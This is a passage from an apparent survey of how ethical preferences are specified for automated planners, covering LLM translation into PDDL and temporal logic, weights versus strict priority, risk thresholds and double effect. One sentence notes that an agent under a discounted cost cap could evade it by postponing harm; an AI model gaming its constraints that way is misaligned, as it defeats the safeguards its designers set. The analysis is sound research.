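1. The user uploads the PDDL files, describes the initial state and any assumptions, enters the principles and chooses a language model.
2. The model proposes rules and explains why it wrote each one. The user can change, delete or add rules, and then gives each ethical feature a significance from 1 to 5.
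3. The model translates the rules into code in PDDL-Ethical, the extension of PDDL for such rules, and the user reviews the code next to the rules.
4. The user compares the plan found with the rules to the plan found without them.

The examples concern autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue. The intended users include experts in such fields, who need to know PDDL (p. 3). Zhong and colleagues recognise that these experts probably won't know it, and leave that problem to future work. They report no user study, so it isn't known whether people catch the model's mistakes or simply approve what it proposes.

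Anyone can rate something from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently. Suppose one nurse gives danger a 5 and delay a 4, and another gives danger a 5 and delay a 1. Both may mean only that danger is worse. If the planner uses the ratings directly as costs, two delays are worse than one dangerous act under the first nurse's ratings (8 against 5), but it takes six delays to be worse under the second's (6 against 5).

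The scale also makes splitting worse. No feature can have a rating below 1, so if "annoying people" has a 1 and the language model divides it into three features, their ratings must add up to at least 3. In this pipeline the model controls how finely the features are divided, so its wording can change how much a consideration counts. The user has no obvious way to notice this.

The fourth page partly solves this by letting the user see a bad plan, then go back and change the ratings that led to it. But one plan for one problem tests only a few of the trade-offs that the ratings imply. A more informative page would show two plans that test a specific trade-off, such as one plan with a single dangerous act and another with two delays, and let the user say whether they agree with the planner's choice.

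### From plain sentences to formal constraints

Several other systems let people write what they want in ordinary language. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing formal constraints takes considerable expertise, and that penalties in a reward function are also hard for non-experts to set and often hard to change later. Translation from ordinary language could therefore help with both approaches.

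According to *CaStL* (2024), no system at the time that translated plain language into PDDL directly handled tasks with constraints as well as a goal. Systems that translated into temporal logic could handle conditions on order, but had shown this only in two-dimensional worlds with two actions, entering a place and not entering it. Zhong and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Favier and others that uses a language model to break down a user's constraints and write them in PDDL3.

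*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It uses standard planning problems about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. Three annotators wrote 100 constraints for each, averaging about 16 words, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." Four language models then either wrote a plan or translated the problem and the constraint into a formal language for a solver. The formal languages were PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and the input language of a general logic solver. A program checked each plan against a correct, hand-written version of the problem.

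Adding a single sentence consistently halved performance. This test is stricter than a similarity score, because a translation succeeds only if the resulting plan obeys the constraint.

No formal language was best for every kind of constraint. PDDL3's notation for constraints can't express the sentence about the red and yellow blocks, because the sentence concerns actions, so the model has to alter other parts of the problem. LTL can express it with "next". But in the LTL version, the model also had to describe in logic how the whole environment works, and Huang and colleagues left out constraints that change the initial state because adding them was impractical. Temporal logic is therefore not automatically a better target for translation just because it is more expressive.

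Mantenoglou and colleagues instead tested how well language models plan under constraints. Their program generates constraints in PDDL3, translates them into English with fixed templates, and asks the models for the shortest valid plan. In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball. This takes 4 actions without constraints, but 14 if a green door must stay locked and a box must end up in another room. Models including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek R1 did worse as the number of constraints increased. On this problem, R1 ignored the constraint about the box. These results are a reason to use a formal planner to find the plan, at least with models of that generation, but they don't measure how well the models translate.

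The templates may be the more useful part for elicitation. They produce sentences such as "the following expression must hold in every state", followed by a description of the locked door. The English is clumsy, but it states the "always" that people tend to leave out. Because a fixed program generates the sentence, the sentence can't misstate the formula, as one written by a language model might.

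Translation without constraints has improved quickly. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write PDDL files, check their syntax, run a planner and revise the files for up to 50 steps. A second model, which does not see the PDDL, checks the resulting plan for violations of the original description. The system produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains held out for testing, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier translators and at most 74.5% for language models that planned directly.

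Similar loops might well recover much of the performance lost in Huang and colleagues' test, though the two tests use different problems, and PDDLCoder's test had no added constraints. Laule and colleagues can run a plan in a simulator to see whether it reaches the goal. Ethical preferences raise a further difficulty, because a simulator can show that the robot sounded its horn but not whether it should have.

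These tests also cover only conditions that a plan must meet. They don't measure whether a model can translate a sentence such as "being polite matters, but less than being on time", as it would have to for a value base or a PDDL3 metric.

### What is left for people to decide

Automatic translation can save people from having to put G and U in the right places, but it can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. In Greenman and colleagues' second round, 18 answers were correct for a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" might or might not be true if the blue light is already on. A better translator would still have to pick one reading or ask which was meant.

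The hospital might tell its robot to apologise after sounding the horn. Two possible translations are:

```
G(do(robot, horn) → F do(robot, apologise))
G(do(robot, horn) → X(¬do(robot, horn) U do(robot, apologise)))
```

Under the first formula, one apology at the end is enough for any number of blasts. Under the second, the robot has to apologise before it sounds the horn again. A program could find a short history that satisfies only one of the formulas, such as "horn, horn, apologise", and ask a nurse whether that would be all right. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) recommend something similar for descriptions of actions in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of about 80 works. They suggest generating several candidates and refining them, because a system that generates only one may miss constraints that people expect.

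The survey also notes that many translators still require users to describe every relevant fact in detail. If the robot's model doesn't represent whether patients are asleep, no translator can make the robot avoid waking them. Deciding which facts matter is part of the ethical work, and it comes before assigning weights or writing formulas.

For the order of importance, translation by a program helps preference languages more than weights. A program could write "Never endanger anyone, and try not to be late or rude" directly as a value base with two levels. To turn it into a PDDL3 metric, the program would have to invent numbers, because the sentence gives no exchange rates, and the nurses would then need to check trade-offs they had never stated. Writing formulas was the main obstacle to using them, and programs increasingly do this well. Translation doesn't make it any easier to decide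 on the ratios, which is the main obstacle to using weights.

This advantage depends on the nurses always putting the higher-ranked value first. If they would accept a tiny risk to avoid a long delay, the value base is easy to obtain but wrong, and a designer still has to ask how much risk they would accept to avoid how much delay.

People's preferences can also change. In a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to balance several objectives, Timon Deschamps develops a method for adapting to such changes. For example, a hospital that opens a children's ward may want a quieter robot. With a good translator, the nurses could edit a sentence and look at a few new plans, whereas with weights they would first have to work out which numbers to change and by how much.

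## Should many small wrongs be able to outweigh a grave one?

If the nurses rank safety above courtesy, a planner with a value base will never endanger one person to spare others annoyance, no matter how many there are. A planner with fixed weights will do so once enough people would be annoyed. Philosophers have argued for decades about which is morally right.

### The argument against adding up

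The case against weights is that some wrongs are so grave that no number of certain lesser wrongs is as bad as one of them, but if every wrong has a fixed weight, enough lesser wrongs always add up to more than one grave wrong. If both claims are true, fixed weights put some plans in the wrong order.

If wrongs are given numeric weights and added up, enough small ones will outweigh a grave one unless their number is limited. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, give the example of a doctor who can either save a patient or hand out chocolates. If saving a life is worth 10, a chocolate is worth 1 and there are eleven people to please, the chocolates outweigh the life by 11 to 10. Giving a life a higher value only raises the number of people needed. Grandi and colleagues rejected weights for this reason, and Kolker and colleagues have much the same objection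 to a scale on which ten injuries equal a death.

So the dispute is about the other premise. The standard example compares an innocent person's life with any number of mild, brief headaches, and Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses it at length. Many people think no number of headaches is worth a life, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this obviously true.

In 1977, John Taurek argued that the number of people harmed doesn't matter even when each would suffer an equal harm. In his view, someone who can save either one stranger or five others has no duty to save the five, because nobody suffers five deaths. The qualitative comparison of a value base comes close to this position. If each person's survival is a separate value at level 1, saving the one and saving the five are incomparable under the qualitative comparison, whereas saving the five is better under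 the quantitative one.

T. M. Scanlon took a more moderate position in 1998. In his example, a man at a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free the man however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. But Scanlon lets numbers matter when the harms are equally serious. A value base with the quantitative comparison has the same structure, since it counts only within a level.

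Alastair Norcross argued in the 1990s that enough small harms can outweigh a grave one. One death seems less bad than a thousand people each losing both legs, which seems less bad than a million people each losing a foot, and so on through broken fingers and sprained wrists to headaches. If every step is right and "worse than" is transitive, some enormous number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who accepts transitivity but denies this conclusion has to reject a step, and so hold that no number of one harm is as bad as a single case of another that is only slightly worse.

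With a value base, the designer has to choose that step. If "nobody breaks an arm" is at level 1 and "nobody breaks a wrist" is at level 2, the planner will let everyone on a ward break a wrist to prevent one visitor from breaking an arm. A wide gap between levels, such as between death and annoyance, is much easier to defend, but the designer still has to assign a level to the harms in between.

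Strict priority also doesn't follow from safety and punctuality having no common unit. Ruth Chang points out that incommensurable values can still be compared in clear cases, when one option has a great deal of one value and the other has hardly any of the other value. Slightly startling a porter is a trivial safety matter, while keeping a ward's supplies back for a whole day is a serious failure of punctuality. A nurse can judge the delay to be worse without an exchange rate between the two values, and a value base that always puts safety first gets this case wrong. The lack of a common unit is a better reason to leave some plans incomparable than to rank one value above the other.

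### When a grave wrong is only possible

The argument so far concerns outcomes that are certain. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that strict prohibitions run into trouble when they aren't. In their example, the only way to save several people is to kill a skier who is endangering them, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. Such a theory needs one of three rules:

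- Zero tolerance: any chance of a grave wrong takes priority over all lesser considerations.
- Maximal tolerance: the priority applies only if the wrong is certain.
- A threshold: the priority applies only if the probability of the wrong is above some level.

To test zero tolerance, suppose the hospital robot has a choice of two routes, and a delay would inconvenience people without harming them.

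| Route | Time | Chance of injuring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 minutes | 3 in 10 million |
| Service tunnel | 45 minutes | 2 in 10 million |

Under zero tolerance, the robot always takes the tunnel. It accepts 41 extra minutes to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of injury, and it would accept an extra year. If it were allowed to stay in the storage room, it would never leave. A planner that added up penalties would choose the tunnel only if it penalized an injury more than 410 million minutes of delay, about 780 years.

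Maximal tolerance fails in the opposite way, because hardly anything is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Frank Jackson's case of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably bring relief. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. A ban on killing that applied only when death was certain would not rule out either of those two drugs.

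Using an infinite penalty instead of a rank makes things worse. In Martin Smith's example, a doctor must choose between three medicines for a patient who will die without treatment. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, one a 1% chance and one a tiny chance. Any positive fraction of an infinite penalty is infinite, so all three have the same expected value and the doctor may pick any of them. Comparing expected values level by level gives the right answer here, because the doctor then compares the chances of killing the patient, but it still sends the robot through the tunnel.

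### Testing the threshold

Martin Smith describes how a threshold could work. The planner deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then compares expected values level by level. With a threshold of one in a million, it ignores the risk on both routes, and the robot sensibly takes the corridor.

But the robot has to make more than one delivery. Four trips along the corridor have a combined risk of about 12 in 10 million, above the threshold. At 50 deliveries a day, the risk over a year is about 1 in 180. So each trip is permissible whether or not the robot makes the others, but making all of them is not. Huemer thinks this result violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

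A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series of trips, but then the robot would have to stop after the third. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to run more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person. Even if each conviction carried only a 1 in 20,000 risk, a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people, so no large society could have criminal courts. Applying the threshold to each jury's decisions separately also has odd results. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure.

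A different reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer tests a limit of a 10% risk to any one innocent person, using the example of a soldier who has three ways to end a just war. Each would save far more lives than it would take.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
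| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids the first tactic and permits the other two, which is absurd. *Absolutist AI* (2023) criticises probability thresholds on similar grounds, because they treat a small risk of killing one person like the same risk of killing a billion. It also objects that, above the threshold, an agent must always take the smaller risk, whatever else it must sacrifice. If the risks on both of the robot's routes were slightly above the threshold, it would again have to take the tunnel.

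The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely a model divides outcomes. In another of Martin Smith's examples, someone offers a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million, and the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 5 million. If one pill is poisoned, the risk is negligible. If ten are, the risk is 1 in a million, which is too high. But if the model lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the planner deletes all ten. If the model lists the harmless pills separately as well, the planner deletes every outcome and has nothing left to compare. This matters in practice because adding detail to a model usually splits its outcomes.

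Martin Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver would need a special explanation. Drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, however one divides the pile, so the risk of poison is never negligible. This stops the splitting, but it seems to make the size of the pile irrelevant, because drawing the one poisoned pill from ten trillion needs no more explanation than drawing it from ten. Someone would also have to give the planner a ranking of outcomes by abnormality.

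### Priority without a threshold

A planner can prevent any number of headaches from outweighing a death by counting each additional headache for less, an approach Martin Smith mentions and rejects. If the first headache counts 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2. If a death has a disvalue of 2 million, sparing someone a single headache justifies a risk of death of up to 1 in 2 million, and no number of headaches justifies a risk above 1 in a million. This works like a threshold, but the planner deletes nothing and maximises expected utility, so splitting outcomes makes no difference.

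The drawback is that people's headaches count unequally. The twenty-first counts about a millionth as much as the first, so whether the robot should take a small risk to help one patient depends on how many strangers also have headaches. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows that the problem is general. Given modest further assumptions, nobody can consistently hold both that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another and that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect.

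Another option is to give strict priority only to requirements that an agent can be nearly sure of meeting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) puts an instruction to shut down strictly ahead of an AI system's other tasks, and argues that complying with it is more tractable than being harmless because it involves less ambiguity and uncertainty. The hospital robot's ban on using the horn near the theatre is similar, since the robot knows whether it is sounding the horn. But in choosing where "near" ends, the designer has already decided which risks are too high. And if the robot's location sensor is sometimes wrong, sounding the horn anywhere has some chance of breaking the ban.

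Huemer concludes that all weights should be finite. If a wrong that is certain to happen has a weight of W, a probability p of that wrong has a weight of p × W. Rights can still have such high weights that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. This seems the most workable answer for a robot that takes small, known risks thousands of times a year, although it means accepting that sparing enough visitors annoyance would justify a dangerous act.

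### Designs between weights and strict priority

Gervois and colleagues let a designer state which values supersede which and leave the other pairs unranked. Action A is better than action B if A does better on at least one value and, for every value on which B does better, A also does better on some value that supersedes that one. If life supersedes the pleasure of chocolate, the doctor should save the patient. If neither supersedes the other, the two actions are incomparable.

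This can express some opinions that levels can't. A hospital might hold that safety supersedes courtesy but leave confidentiality unranked against both. Putting confidentiality on the same level as safety would place it above courtesy, and putting it on the same level as courtesy would place it below safety. But even a slight advantage on a superseding value still outweighs any loss on the values it supersedes. If the designer measures safety as a probability, the robot takes the tunnel again.

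Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, use ethics as a constraint. Their planner looks for the policy that performs its task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. Each principle has a tolerance, τ, and two of them give opposite answers to the question of many small wrongs:

- The Golden Rule: no action may lower anyone's expected prospects by more than τ.
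- Act utilitarianism: the total expected value for everyone must be within τ of the best available total.

Suppose the tolerance is 1, one action causes eleven people a loss of 0.9 each, and the only alternative causes one person a loss of 1.1. The Golden Rule permits the first action and forbids the alternative, and would do so even if the first action affected a million people. Act utilitarianism adds up the losses, which total 9.9 and 1.1, so it forbids the first action and permits the alternative. Nashed and colleagues compared the two principles in a simulation of cars merging into a lane, where a car with the right of way can continue or let others in. The principles produced different policies, except for one in which the car always continues.

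Other researchers state the constraint differently. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses it in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, and presents a learning method that finds a policy that is at least a local optimum among those that obey the constraint. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents with ranked moral norms, describes constraints that cap the expected total of each kind of cost. Such a cap covers a whole run, so an agent can't evade it by splitting a risk into steps. But the totals are discounted, so later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 100 steps from now counts only 37% as much as the same harm now, so an agent could stay under the cap by postponing the harm.

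A constraint also gives the planner no guidance if no policy meets it, as Kolker and colleagues point out. Ranked goals avoid this problem, but a planner needs a way to combine them with probabilities. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) combines LTLf with two operators. One means "this, or failing that, this", and the other gives one preference priority over another. Each history gets a score between 0 and 1 based on its place in the resulting order, and the planner minimises the expected score.

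For a robot that prefers safe to unsafe, and then prompt to late, the scores are:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe and prompt | 0.2 |
| Safe but late | 0.4 |
| Unsafe but prompt | 0.6 |
| Unsafe and late | 0.8 |

Asking people to move is safe but causes a delay, so it scores 0.4. The chime avoids the delay but startles a surgeon with probability p, which gives it an expected score of 0.2(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.2 + 0.4p. This is lower than 0.4 whenever p is below one half, so the robot would run a 49% risk of startling a surgeon to avoid a delay, although the designer gave safety priority. The even spacing of the scores sets an exchange rate between safety and delay that nobody chose.

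A planner can avoid inventing scores by comparing whole probability distributions. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives an example with three outcomes ranked from worst to best, without numeric values. One option has a 30% chance of the worst outcome and a 70% chance of the middle one. The other has a 70% chance of the middle outcome and a 30% chance of the best. Expected value is undefined without numbers, but the second option is clearly better. It stochastically dominates the first because, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of a result that good or better.

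*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) applies a version of this test to robots whose goals are only partly ranked, and looks for a policy that no other policy dominates. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) proves that a planner can find such a policy by solving a problem with several objectives and no fixed weights between them. In the chime example, neither option dominates for any p between 0 and 1, because the chime gives the robot a better chance of being both safe and prompt, while asking gives it a better chance of being at least safe. A tiny risk therefore no longer overrides everything else, but even a 99% risk doesn't rule out the chime.

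### Should Hal steal the insulin?

Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure they adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It involves looking back from each possible outcome and asking whether the decision that led to it is still defensible. In their test case, Hal, who is diabetic, chooses between stealing his neighbour Carla's insulin, with an expected utility of −5, and waiting two hours for a delivery, with an expected utility of −8.4 and a 0.84 probability of death.

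The procedure has four steps:

1. For every outcome of every policy, the program constructs an argument that choosing the policy was right, given that it led to this outcome.
2. An argument for one policy attacks an argument for another if, according to some moral theory, its outcome is better and its policy also had better prospects at the start.
3. An attack fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.
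4. For each theory, the program adds up the probabilities of a policy's outcomes that are under attack. The sum over all theories is the policy's non-acceptability, and the program selects the policy with the lowest.

Under the requirement about prospects, bad luck alone is not grounds for an attack. If Hal steals the insulin and both he and Carla die, utilitarianism provides no attack, because waiting had a lower expected utility, even though it might have turned out better. If he waits and dies, utilitarianism does provide an attack, because stealing had a higher expected utility and might have saved them both. An absolute ban on stealing provides an attack on every outcome in which he steals.

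| Ranking of the theories | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Ban on stealing first | 0 | 1 | wait |
| Equal rank | 0.84 | 1 | wait |

Equal rank strongly favours the ban on stealing here, though it sounds neutral. Stealing always has a non-acceptability of 1, since every one of its outcomes includes a theft, while the figure for waiting is the probability that Hal dies. Even if waiting were 99% likely to kill him, the program would still recommend it. The procedure measures how likely a decision is to be indefensible, but not how serious the wrong would be, so at equal rank a theft counts as much as a death.

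The compromise, waiting an hour and then stealing if he is still alive, does worst. Its outcomes are open to attack from utilitarianism with a probability of 0.76 and from the ban with a probability of 0.4, for a total of 1.16.

The procedure doesn't resolve the objection about ten injuries and a death either. If utilitarianism is the only theory, the policy with the highest expected utility is never open to attack, so the program always selects it, whatever trade-offs the utilities imply. The designer can prevent many small wrongs from outweighing a grave one only by putting the small wrongs and the grave one under different theories and ranking those theories.

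In a longer version of the case, the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. Someone may catch him on the way to Carla's house, and Carla may die without her supply. The program treats Hal's life and Carla's life as separate theories. When the two rank equally, it selects stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. If Carla's life ranks first, any risk to her is impermissible, so Hal has to stay at home. This is another case of zero tolerance, and it leaves him about one chance in 90 million of surviving.

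Adding an absolute ban on stealing at equal rank raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but this time the program still selects stealing, probably because Hal rarely gets as far as the theft. The increase of 0.128 matches his chance of surviving the first two ten-minute periods without being caught, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8. An absolute ban therefore counts for less against a theft that will probably fail, which few people who believe in such a ban would accept.

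## Can weights capture how a plan brings about its results?

A weight must be assigned to some ethical feature of a plan. So far, these features have mostly been facts that hold during or after the plan, or actions that occur in it. Many people also care how a harm is connected to the goal. They think it is worse to hurt someone in order to get a result than as a side effect of getting it, even if the injury is the same.

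### Two ways through a door

Suppose the hospital robot has to get through a closed door. A patient is sitting beside an emergency button that opens it, and she will press the button if something frightens her. The robot has two ways to get the door open:

- unlock: the robot sends a signal, and the door opens with a loud bang that frightens the patient.
- lunge: the robot lunges at the patient, who takes fright and presses the button.

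After either action, the robot moves through the door. The states are the same in both cases:

- (unlock, move): { }, then {frightened, open}, then {frightened, open, destination}
- (lunge, move): { }, then {frightened, open}, then {frightened, open, destination}

If arriving is worth 5 and frightening the patient is worth −2, both plans total 3. Adding up the damage after every step doesn't distinguish them either, since the patient is frightened for equally long. But when the robot lunges, it uses her fear to open the door, whereas her fear plays no part in opening it when the robot sends the signal.

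If neither action is bad in itself, the six principles that Lindner and colleagues formalised for judging a finished plan give these verdicts:

| Principle | It forbids a plan if | (unlock, move) | (lunge, move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | an action in it is bad in itself | permitted | permitted |
| Utilitarianism | the agent could reach a state with a higher total | permitted | permitted |
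| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would have prevented a harm | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimov's first law | the agent could have prevented a harm by doing anything else | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | a harm is a means to the goal | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | it fails any of five conditions | permitted | forbidden |

The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is the most complex of the six. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan has to meet all of these conditions:

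1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one of the agent's goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to a goal.
5. The utilities of the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

Both of the robot's plans meet conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only one meets condition 4. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever meets all five conditions. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails condition 1, because the model marks pushing as bad, and condition 4, because his death is what stops the trolley.

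Condition 5 is a weighted sum, so double effect does use weights. But a high total can't make up for failing any of the other conditions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) similarly requires an action's net utility to exceed a threshold and adds separate conditions about what the agent intends.

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) replace the sum with a relation of proportionality between harms and benefits. They consider a purely numerical order unsuitable when a dilemma involves different kinds of things, such as human lives and strategic goods. Their relation can hold in only one direction. For example, hitting someone who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill someone who has hit you is not.

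Double effect also has gaps. In the plan (unlock, lunge, move), the robot opens the door and then lunges at the patient for no reason. Because the door is already open, her fear is not a means to anything, so the plan meets all five conditions. The do-no-harm principle forbids this plan, but it also forbids sending the signal.

### Giving the feature a weight

A defender of weights could reply that the designer can add "uses a harm as a means" to the list of ethical features and give it a penalty of, say, 4. The plan with the lunge then totals 3 − 4 = −1, while the plan with the signal still totals 3.

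This works, and it also lets the robot lunge when enough is at stake, which double effect never allows. Suppose the signal is broken and the blood will save a life, so arriving is worth 50. Lunging then totals 50 − 2 − 4 = 44, and staying put totals 0. Most people would probably want the robot to lunge in this case.

The penalty is useful only if the planner can detect when a harm is a means, which depends on the rest of the plan and on how the world works. Adding 4 to the cost of every lunge would also penalize lunges whose harm is not a means. In (unlock, lunge, move), the fear caused by the lunge serves no purpose, and if the robot lunges to push a patient clear of a falling shelf, her fear is a side effect. A designer who adds this feature keeps the weights but makes most of the moral judgments when defining the feature.

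Lindner and colleagues define a means counterfactually. A harm is a means to a goal if the plan would fail to reach the goal once the harm was deleted from the effects of some of its actions. The rest of the plan runs as before, except that the program skips any action that no longer works. If lunging didn't frighten the patient, she wouldn't press the button and the robot wouldn't get through, so her fear is a means. In the plan where the bang frightens her, the door would open even without her fear, which is therefore a side effect.

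Simpler definitions of a means misclassify some effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed that one effect is a means to a second effect if the first is a precondition of an action that comes before the action producing the second. Lindner and colleagues test this definition in a workshop version of their paper, using a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob, followed by Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving Bob, which comes before serving Alice. By this definition, then, Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea, which is absurd.

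When an effect occurs more than once, the counterfactual definition can give different answers depending on which occurrences are deleted. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, deleting the light from either one leaves the room lit, so the program has to delete both to show that light is a means to seeing. But if the robot presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp ends in the same state when both presses are deleted, and only deleting one of them changes the result. Lindner and colleagues therefore check every combination of occurrences, which means up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 altered versions of a plan that frightens the patient ten times.

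The result also depends on how the designer divides the world into facts. In Lindner and colleagues' model of the footbridge, "dead on the track" is a single fact. Deleting it leaves the man on the bridge, so the trolley kills the five. If the model had separate facts for being on the track and being dead, deleting only the death would leave a living man on the track, where his body would still stop the trolley. His death would no longer count as a means, and pushing him would fail only condition 1. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and adjusting the penalty doesn't solve it.

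Preference languages need the same causal analysis. An LTLf formula is true or false of one history, whereas deciding whether something is a means requires comparing that history with others that didn't happen. The designer could write G¬do(robot, lunge), which picks the right plan here, but only after working out that lunging succeeds through fear. The formula would also forbid lunging to save the patient from the falling shelf. Once a program has done the analysis, its result can be represented as a feature with a penalty, or as a value at some level of a value base.

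### Can every moral theory be restated as maximisation?

The reply about adding a feature is an instance of a general strategy philosophers call consequentializing. As James Dreier described it in 1993, the strategy is to build whatever is relevant about an action under a theory into the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets what Dreier called a "lexically prior negative weight", which in the terms used here is a rank. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be restated this way without changing its verdicts.

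Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the strategy has limits. He takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Any two agents with the same options have the same right choices.
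- At least one option is always right.
- If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right in any choice where the right one is available.

Theories that treat rights as limits on each agent's own conduct fail the condition about agents. Suppose two hospital robots, A and B, must each never frighten a patient, even to stop the other from frightening one. If the only possible outcomes are that A frightens a patient or that B does, A should choose the second and B the first, so the two robots cannot share one ranking of the outcomes.

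A hospital can easily avoid this problem by giving each robot its own metric. Brown rejects the corresponding solution in philosophy because there would no longer be a single good that everyone ought to maximise. That is a serious problem for a theory of what goodness is, but it hardly matters for a robot's specification.

Theories with absolute prohibitions can fail the condition that some option is always right, as Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect does in the footbridge case. Pushing the man is the only plan that saves the five, and the principle forbids it. A planner that looks for the highest-scoring plan would push him because it has no other plan to choose. To respect the principle, it must also check whether the best plan is good enough to carry out, and return no plan if it isn't. A planner that uses ranks needs the same check.

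Brown's example for the remaining condition is a rule that accepts any option with at least 80% of the highest available well-being.

| Options | Lowest acceptable well-being | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

The option with 80 is wrong in one choice and right in the other, although the option with 100 is available both times. No fixed ranking can produce this if the agent must always choose the highest-ranked option. A planner that uses weights can still follow the rule by finding the highest total and then accepting any plan whose total is close enough to it.

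Most participants on both sides of the debate had accepted that consequentializing works for every plausible moral theory. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that it fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics.

Brown's definition also specifies only which acts are right, not why they are right. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the more important question is whether one should restate a theory in this way, assuming that one can. The penalty of 4 makes the robot choose the signal over the lunge, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with using a patient's fear.

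### Kagan's objection to adding up

Even if the list of features is complete, adding them up may be the wrong way to combine them. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) makes this objection to a common style of argument in moral philosophy. The best-known example of this style comes from James Rachels, who in 1975 compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One holds the boy under water, while the other finds him already drowning and stands by until he is dead. Rachels thought the two men behave equally badly, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

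The argument relies on the assumption that if a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes no difference in any. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan responds by finding another pair that differs only in the same factor but in which killing seems far worse than letting die. Cases like Philippa Foot's form such a pair. A driver is rushing to save five people. In one case, she drives past a stranger who will die without her help. In the other, she drives over a stranger trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies either way, but most people judge the second case much worse.

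Let k be the extra penalty for killing someone instead of letting them die. The judgement about the cousins implies that k is zero, while the judgement about the drivers implies that it is well above zero. If both judgements are right, no fixed value of k fits them.

Kagan also asks why moral factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. If they are multiplied, a factor can make a large difference in one case and none in another where a different factor is zero.

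One could reply that killing is worse in both pairs, and that the wickedness of the two cousins makes the difference hard to notice. But if the penalty is the same size in both pairs, it must be large enough to account for the difference between the drivers. It seems odd that people would completely overlook such a large penalty in the case of the cousins.

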